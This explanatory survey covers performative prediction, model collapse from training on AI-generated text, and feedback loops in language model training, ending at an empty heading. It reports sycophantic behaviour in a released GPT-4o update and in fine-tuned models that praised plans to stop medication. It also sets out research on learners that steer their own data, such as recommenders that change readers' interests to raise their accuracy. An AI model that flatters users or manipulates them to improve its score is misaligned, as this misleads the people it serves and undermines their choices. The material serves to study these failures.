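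Suppose a shop predicts weekly sales of a toy and gives the toy more shelf space when it expects to sell more. If the prediction is θ, average sales are 10 + εθ. Under squared error, the best prediction for any set of records is their average, so each retraining gives

θ(next) = 10 + εθ

With ε = 0.5, successive predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. In general the prediction is stable when θ = 10 + εθ, which gives

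θ = 10/(1 − ε)

Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from this point by ε. For any ε between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks and the prediction settles. With ε = 1.2, the formula still gives a stable point, at −50, but retraining moves the prediction away from it. The predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing by larger amounts. This is a runaway loop, although a lack of shelf space or customers would soon limit sales in a real shop.

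Perdomo and colleagues prove a general theorem with the same structure. It uses these constants:

| Constant | What it limits |
|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | How much the data can change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions differ by at most εd. |
| β (smoothness) | How fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. |
| γ (strong convexity) | How flat the loss curve can be. Its slope must change by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters. |

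The theorem measures the difference between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If

ε < γ/β

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs by at most βεd. Since the slope of each loss curve changes by at least γ per unit, the lowest points of the two curves are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining both models therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, the models get closer every round. With a ratio of 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

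For squared error, (y − θ)², both β and γ equal 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The shop's predictions stop converging and start diverging at this same threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss has no curvature, the best parameter can jump between the two ends of its range forever, however weakly predictions affect the data. They tested the theory on real credit records, with simulated applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. They chose the strength of this response, so the test does not show what ε is in actual lending.

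### Stable does not mean optimal

In the shop, the stable prediction is also optimal because the forecast changes average sales but not how much they vary. Now suppose that outcomes always average 0 but have a variance of 2 − θ, where θ is a prediction between 0 and 1. The average squared error is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, plus the variance:

θ² + 2 − θ

| Prediction θ | Squared error from the wrong mean | Variance | Total loss |
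|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Retraining settles at θ = 0 after one round, because 0 is the mean of any data it could receive. But the loss is lowest at θ = 1/2. That prediction is wrong on average, and its loss is lower only because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low loss. Learning means fitting the current data well, and steering means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to fit. Repeated retraining does not optimize for steering, although some other training methods reward it.

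A model can also steer outcomes by exaggerating its predictions, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 30% of the other would succeed if the model predicted 50% for everyone. Raising or lowering the prediction for a group moves its success rate in the same direction by a fifth as much. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, but the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. Its squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

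Stable and optimal models are close when predictions have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. So an organisation whose predictions barely affect the world loses little by retraining until the model settles.

### What a stable model can still get wrong

A stable model does not necessarily describe what would happen without it. The shop correctly predicts 20 sales, but it would have sold 10 if it had predicted 0. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework omits the case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deployment.

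Stability also doesn't make a model fair. In the example with two groups, the stable model is accurate for both, but using it has widened the gap between their success rates from 40 percentage points to 50. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how this might happen in medicine. If doctors have long undertreated a group of patients, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them. If doctors then withhold scarce treatment from patients with poor predicted outcomes, the group's outcomes will stay poor.

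A stable model can still do harm, as the retrained radiotherapy model does. Retraining it again would leave it unchanged, and patients with fast-growing tumours would continue to die for lack of treatment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a point never contradict the model.

Accuracy is sometimes the wrong goal, as when a hospital forecasts readmissions that it hopes to prevent. Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between researchers who see a prediction's influence on outcomes as potentially useful and others who want to counteract it by modelling how people respond. Stability does not settle that debate because it compares predictions with outcomes without measuring whether those outcomes are desirable.

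### Thresholds and mixtures of models

The convergence theorem requires small changes in a model to have small effects, and a treatment threshold violates this condition. A patient whose predicted risk rises from 19.9% to 20% may get a different treatment. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that a single stable model may then not exist. Even when one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems with no known fast general method.

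Their solution is to let an organisation choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is convex, a mixture that is stable to within any desired tolerance exists, however people respond to predictions. Any no-regret algorithm can find one. The average loss of such an algorithm approaches, over time, that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is a no-regret algorithm, and so is retraining on all past data under suitable losses, including squared error.

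The hospital that kept all its old records was therefore already moving towards a stable mixture. Its predictions approached 20% and the average death rate was 20%, so no fixed prediction would have fitted the records better. Although the mixture solves the problem of instability, about 200 of the 1,000 patients still died in an average year, compared with 100 if the hospital had given the extra treatment every year.

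Deploying many models is also expensive. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same researchers, observes that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. It gives a method that needs roughly d × log(1/tolerance) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. This is a great improvement for small models, but the number of deployments also grows in proportion to d, so the method helps little with a model that has millions of parameters.

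The paper also shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, averaging the parameters of the models in a mixture found by this method gives a single stable model.

### Measuring the effect in real deployments

Thresholds complicate the theory but make the effect of acting on a prediction easier to measure. Some schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just above and just below it should be very similar, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would indicate the effect of the help. Farina and Perdomo report that a 2025 study of Wisconsin public schools found such a jump, with students just below the cutoff more likely to graduate. They also cite evidence from medicine and online search, and call the assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and gradually "patently false in practice".

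A jump in outcomes at a cutoff shows that acting on a prediction changed the outcome for people near the cutoff, but it doesn't show whether the same was true for people far from it, or what happened when someone retrained the model on the results. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect whether an outcome depends on the prediction as well as on the person's features.

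For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, in which only randomly chosen care-givers have access to the model. Comparing patient outcomes between care-givers with and without access shows whether the model helps. A before-and-after comparison is less reliable, because other policies and general trends may change at the same time. They add that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, so monitoring based on it would miss a harmful model whose AUC had improved.

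Such a trial could also help with retraining. In the hospital with the 20% threshold, 40% of the patients with the dangerous pattern would still die if their care-givers didn't have the model, and a model retrained on those patients' records would still warn about the pattern. But once the trial had shown that the warnings saved lives, the hospital would find it hard to justify withholding them from anyone, and it would then have no new unaffected records for retraining.

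## Language models trained on their own output and on user approval

Developers of language models are also running short of data that their models have not affected. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web, where people now publish a great deal of text that earlier models wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages open to crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

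Developers also train models on ratings from users, many of whom are already used to an earlier version. This creates a separate loop that favours whatever users rate highly, and it can change a model even if none of the model's own text goes back into the data. Training on model-written text, by contrast, passes a model's habits and errors on to its successors whether or not anyone likes them.

### A hundred generations of copying

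*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as the damage that builds up when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, the "tails" of the data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The main cause is that each generation trains on only a finite sample. Imperfect training and models that are too simple for the data can add to the damage.

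Suppose a model describes adult heights by a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Someone draws 100 heights from it, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable), throws the old model away and repeats the process. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean sits slightly closer to the sample than the true one does, the variance comes out a little too low. On average it shrinks each time by a factor of

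(n − 1)/n = 99/100

and after 100 generations the share that remains is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A few runs that keep much more of the variance pull this average up. A typical run keeps only about 13%, which means a standard deviation of 3.6 cm instead of 10. The mean also drifts, typically by about 8 cm. The hundredth model might therefore describe a population in which nearly everyone is between 171 and 185 cm tall.

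Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the average variance at its original value. But the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero because gains and losses multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for this version, showing that the variance goes to zero with certainty while the expected squared distance between the model and the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growing distance comes from the drift of the mean and not from the loss of the tails. The growth also depends on how the variance is estimated. With maximum likelihood, the average squared drift of the mean never exceeds the original variance, so the loop is still degenerate but the distance no longer grows without limit.

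Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million heights per generation instead of 100, the model would keep 99.99% of its variance after 100 generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also studied a model that only records how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, a word that appears ten times has an 82% chance, and a word that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive. A large body of text could therefore look much the same on average while its rarest words disappeared.

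### From architecture to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested how training on its own output affects OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better. Training on real Wikipedia text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When they then trained each new generation of the model on text from the previous one, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, perplexity rose only slightly.

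One prompt concerned medieval church towers. The ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Part of this narrowing probably comes from the researchers' use of beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random according to the model's probabilities. This removes unusual wording in every round, however large the sample. When the researchers penalised repetition, the models did even worse.

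### Keeping the original data

These experiments discarded most or all of the old data after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Error on the original kind of story rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

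They explain the difference with linear regression, where one can calculate the error exactly. Each generation fits a line (or its equivalent with d inputs) to T data points, then produces T new points from that line with fresh random noise of variance σ². The first model, which trains on real data, has an expected squared error of

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error to what it inherited, and the total after n generations is nE. If data accumulate, the batch that arrives in generation i makes up only 1/i of the training data. Its noise therefore moves the line only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

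E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E.

A larger data set does not by itself keep the error bounded. If the data set grows just as fast but all of it comes from the latest model, the noise averages out over i times as many points. This adds 1/i to the squared error instead of 1/i², and the sum of the 1/i terms has no upper limit.

| Generation | Replace old data | Replace, but with a growing data set | Add to old data |
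|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

(Errors are multiples of E.)

When data accumulate, each new batch counts for less than the last, like each new ball in the patrol urn with full memory.

Although the error in the regression model is bounded, every figure after the first in the last column is worse than 1, so a developer would do better to ignore the synthetic data. Like the outcomes a lender fills in for refused applicants, these data contain no new information. The language models that improved may have done so because a larger data set also meant more training steps. In another experiment, with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the damage but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied by gender, but details such as glasses no longer appeared.

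Developers may also lack the resources to train on all the accumulated data. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) find that the normal distribution in the height example doesn't collapse if all the samples are kept. If each generation trains on only a fixed-size subset of the growing pool, they observe a slow decline instead of an explosive one.

### Is the web on course for collapse?

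Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, an unlimited rise in error, a loss of variety and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not, because error had stopped rising.

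Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline, because nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out and leading developers already hold large collections of human text. They do expect models to lose some rare material, and say nobody knows how much. Several of them also worked on the accumulation studies, so they are not neutral. They cite an opposing view from Dohmatob and co-authors, who hold that serious degradation persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The regression result fits either view, depending on whether a permanent 64% increase in error counts as collapse.

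Whether a model collapses depends on the source of its synthetic data as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train on only synthetic data without collapsing, provided the models that produced that data had stable sources themselves.

The real web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, and AI text is unevenly spread over it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contain such text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked ones, so a developer who favours well-linked sites will take in less of it. These figures count any page with AI-edited text, and they don't measure how much ends up in a training set after filtering. Old archives contain nothing about later events, so a developer who wants to cover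 those events needs recent text, where the AI share is highest.

### Traits that fade, persist or grow

Collapse concerns a general loss of quality and variety. A model might also have a particular tendency, such as flattery, that grows stronger each time a successor trains on its output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

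The researchers gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples: mystical bliss, bad and risky advice ("misalignment"), hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and contempt for humanity. Each model then produced training data for the next. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

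| Training method | What each new model learns from | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The previous model's answers to requests for advice | Trait persists or fades |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Free-form documents by the previous model | Trait persists or fades |
| DPO, continued from the previous model | Pairs of answers, with the previous model's marked as better | Trait often grows |
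| DPO, restarted from the initial model | The same kind of pairs | Trait persists or fades |

Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials with synthetic documents. Growth was also rare with supervised fine-tuning, and it depended on tiny details. Faith in luck grew in one set-up that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger data sets made traits last longer but did not strengthen them, and in some runs bliss held steady for 20 cycles.

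Roe and colleagues then repeated the supervised runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats (25.3%) that reused the same first model, and in 1 of 170 (0.6%) when they retrained that model too. Both figures are hard to generalise. Hopelessness was the trait in 36 of the 43 cases, and without it the first rate is about 6%. The second rate is low partly because many of the retrained first models hardly showed the trait, so there was little to amplify.

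### Why preference training is different

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities for the model at the start of the round. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

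In the continued version, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, which lacked the trait. Suppose the initial model scores 20 for faith in luck, and each round of training adds 8 points to its starting score. Four rounds of continued training then produce 28, 36, 44 and 52, while restarting from the initial model each round produces 28 every time. The starting point π₀ also changes in continued training, so the penalty for moving away from it never pulls the model back towards the original.

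Plain imitation has no such direction. A perfect copy of a model that scores 28 also scores 28, and an imperfect copy usually scores less. Continuing from the previous model is not sufficient either, since Roe and colleagues did this with synthetic documents and found no significant growth. Reliable growth seems to require both a preference that always favors the same direction and training that continues from the previous model.

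Under continued DPO, bliss and faith in luck grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, growth appeared only with an unusually aggressive training schedule and stopped after the second cycle.

When a trait grew, the model was usually damaged too. In one supervised run, the model reached nearly the maximum score for faith in luck by answering almost entirely in lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this damage as a natural limit on the growth, since people would notice a broken model. The limit is weaker under DPO, where most models stayed coherent although their sentences became very short. It was also absent in some supervised runs with sycophancy, where the models still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

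The preference for newer answers was an assumption, like the 20% increase in recorded crime in the Oakland simulation. No real users took part, and they might tire of a trait as it became extreme. The data sets were also tiny compared with those of a commercial model.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a deployed example. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

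OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward meant to encourage this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward made a model use words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" more often, some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training reinforced the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many instances of these words, and GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data.

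This is good evidence that a habit can pass from one commercial model to the next, but weaker evidence of how it passes. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have produced the habit in that model directly. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that the reward was the main cause and that the recycled answers helped to preserve the habit. OpenAI has not published a test that separates the two effects.

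### The flattering update to GPT-4o

User approval was the main factor in an earlier case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

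OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

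Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Neither signal has changed, but training now favours flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

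The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The user trial could not expose excessive flattery because, like the training signal, it relied on what users liked at the time.

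By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

This was only part of a feedback loop. Ratings of earlier answers helped shape a new model, and approval of that model's answers in the trial helped get it released. To complete the loop, OpenAI would have had to train another model on ratings of the flattering version. It has not reported doing so, and it withdrew the update within days. There is also no evidence that the update changed its users, for example by making them rate plain answers lower than before. Testing this would require an experiment in which people used either a flattering or a plain model for some weeks and then all rated the same set of answers.

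However, a full loop could arise under ordinary conditions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes user ratings as a regular part of how its models learn. If each update built on the last and users kept favouring slightly more agreeable answers, the process would resemble continued DPO, the only method in Roe and colleagues' study that reliably amplified traits.

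OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalise flattery that people come to regret. But a model could also score well on long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people, and a longer measurement period gives such changes more time to raise its score.

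## When a learner is rewarded for changing its own data

A model that influences its own data can raise its score either by learning to predict better or by steering the data towards something easier to predict. Research on performative prediction mostly concerns where repeated retraining leads. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether training rewards steering, and whether a learner designed to ignore that reward actually does so.

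### Good, bad and neutral shifts

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) occurs when a system's own predictions or behaviour change its data. For example, a crash-prediction model causes ADS if its warnings make drivers brake, because its data then contain fewer crashes. The designers wanted this shift, even though it makes the predictions self-defeating. If the model is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the shift is not ADS, because the model did not cause the snow.

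A news recommender that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict also causes auto-induced distributional shift. Its accuracy rises, but its designers wanted it to predict its existing readers better rather than change its readership. Krueger and colleagues consider a shift desirable only if it serves the designers' actual goal.

Other shifts in a model's inputs usually matter little. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people reword their prompts to get better results from a language model. Other research it cites suggests a more troubling shift, in which people become less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. If they stop bringing it the tasks it does badly, its record could improve while the model stays the same.

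### Present, revealed and pursued

Suppose a recommender predicts clicks with 80% accuracy for half its readers and 40% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 60%. If the hard-to-predict half leaves, overall accuracy rises to 80%, even though the recommender has not become better at predicting anyone's clicks.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things one might mean by saying that the recommender has an incentive to drive those readers away.

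| The incentive is | if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| present (otherwise absent) | the behaviour would raise the score | Accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%. |
| revealed (otherwise hidden) | the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training | Some part of the training process favours recommenders whose difficult readers have left. |
| pursued (otherwise eschewed) | the learner actually behaves that way | The recommender shows difficult readers articles that put them off. |

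A myopic learner trains only on its immediate score. Readers who leave today affect only its later accuracy, so myopic training should hide the learner's incentive to change its own data without removing it. Engineers do something similar whenever they test a model. Memorising the test answers would raise the model's score, so they hide that incentive by keeping the answers out of the training data.

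A learner may not pursue an incentive even when it is revealed. Working out which articles drive people away might be too difficult, or another way to raise accuracy might be easier to learn. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, and a larger model, or one trained for longer, could behave differently.

Here, an incentive describes how a system's score depends on its behaviour, and does not imply that the system has wishes or plans. A recommender with no incentive to change readers' interests may also have no incentive to preserve them, so it could still change them by accident.

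### The incentive as a path

A causal influence diagram shows where such an incentive could arise. It is a graph in which squares stand for decisions, circles for events and diamonds for scores, with arrows running from causes to effects. For the news site, the important path is

recommendation → which readers stay → later accuracy

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that when such a diagram contains a single decision, it allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a score.

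Standard supervised learning assumes that every data point comes independently from the same unchanging source. Under this assumption, predictions can't affect later data, so the learner has no incentive to change it. It is realistic to assume that a rain forecast won't affect later data, but a news site's predictions do, whether or not its engineers have thought about it.

The rule shows only that an incentive is possible. If all readers were equally predictable, the path would still exist, but the learner would gain nothing by driving some of them away. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether a given training method will reveal it.

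A causal diagram can also easily miss an arrow. Suppose engineers score a recommender by the clicks that a separate model predicts from each reader's original opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. The recommender may therefore still adapt to its influence on people, even though no path seems to run through the opinions it has changed.

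### A bad forecast that makes the next one easier

Krueger and colleagues designed two tests to find out which training methods reveal to a learner the incentive to change its own data. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

The first is a forecasting task without inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. A always has a variance of 1. B normally has a variance of σ², but if the learner's last prediction for A was above 0.5, B is exactly zero.

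The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best predictions for the current step are always both 0. Predicting just above 0.5 for A adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from the loss at the next step. With σ² = 1, the long-run averages are as follows.

| Prediction for A | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

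The worse forecast does better in the long run whenever σ² is more than 0.25. In performative prediction terms, the stable point is then 0 and the optimal point is just above 0.5. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting values near 0 and fails to the extent that its predictions go above 0.5.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds a similar trade-off for yes-or-no outcomes, where training a model to do well on the data it will produce can favour biased predictions that push the outcome's probability towards 0 or 1.

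### A prisoner's dilemma against one's last move

The second test uses reinforcement learning. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more now than cooperating, whatever the previous action was, but cooperating adds a point to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects.

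Krueger and colleagues made the learner myopic by giving future rewards a weight of zero. It should then always defect, which counts as passing. Cooperation counts as failing here because it means accepting a lower score now to create a more favourable situation later, which the designers didn't want.

With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, PBT ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts how an inner loop learns. The inner loop was as myopic as before, and PBT ranked the learners only by their score on the last step of each interval.

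In large populations, learners trained with PBT often failed, predicting above 0.5 in the forecasting test and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and failures were more common in larger ones, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by improving its later data. Failures were also more common with shorter intervals, because the outer loop ran more often. So an engineer who adds PBT just to tune the learning rate could change what a system learns to do, even though the score it trains on stays the same.

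### How a short-sighted learner comes to invest

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that the outer loop works over a longer horizon than the inner loop. Over T steps, constant cooperation costs half a point per step, but every step except the last adds a point to the reward that follows. Compared with constant defection, the net gain is

(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

which is negative for one step, zero for two and positive for anything longer. To test this mechanism on its own, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

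A longer horizon can't explain everything, because PBT also produced cooperation when it ranked learners after every single step. The other mechanism is a correlation between present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its current reward already includes the benefit. If it cooperates with a fixed probability p, its expected reward on any one step is

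p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The expected reward is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Ranking learners by a single reward can therefore favour those that cooperate, even though cooperating always lowers that reward.

A learner that switches to defection does well only briefly. Krueger and colleagues consider five cooperating learners that each earn 0. One starts defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector now earns −1/2. They describe this as a repeating cycle. Under their reward table, though, both defectors soon earn −1/2 while the other three still earn 0, and PBT replaces the defectors within a few more steps. If nothing else changes, all five end up cooperating.

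This kind of selection also occurs outside PBT. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning on language models using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with success. In its simplest experiment, a small artificial policy earned rewards that were not based on a particular trait. The trait still became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when it correlated negatively. It could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it.

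The correlation can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight and had the learner choose at random 10% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would learn to defect. But the learner mostly repeats itself, so most of its data come from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperating can therefore look like the better action.

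In three of five runs, the learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed almost equal, and it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Whenever defecting looked better, the learner defected repeatedly until the poor rewards lowered its estimate for defecting, and then it went back to cooperating.

In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, only ten failed in this way. Every run began from a specially chosen state, with one invented memory of a poor reward for defecting. Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. The result shows that Q-learning can behave non-myopically even when the weight on future rewards is set to zero, but not that it often does.

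### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a reader, favouring the more loyal types. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. Two things then change:

loyalty(next) = loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

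interest in the top article's topic(next) = interest + 0.003

after which the simulation rescales that reader type's interests so that they don't all grow. The change in loyalty alters who visits, which is covariate shift. The change in interests alters what a given type of reader clicks on, which is concept shift.

The experiment used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site. Every ten steps, population-based training (PBT) replaced the less accurate learners with copies of the more accurate ones. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without PBT, using the same random seeds.

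With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of readers and their interests both drifted faster. Interests also ended up further from where they began. The mix of readers typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps, so the site had a degenerate loop as well as a shift in interests.

Some of the faster drift could come from faster learning, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods at equal levels of accuracy. PBT caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

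That reading is plausible, but other explanations are possible. A site's readers are easier to predict once most of them have become alike, so high accuracy is partly a result of the shift. PBT also copies learners between sites whose readers have drifted apart, and a newly copied learner might need more uniform readers to reach the same accuracy. The main results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

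### Was the shift built in?

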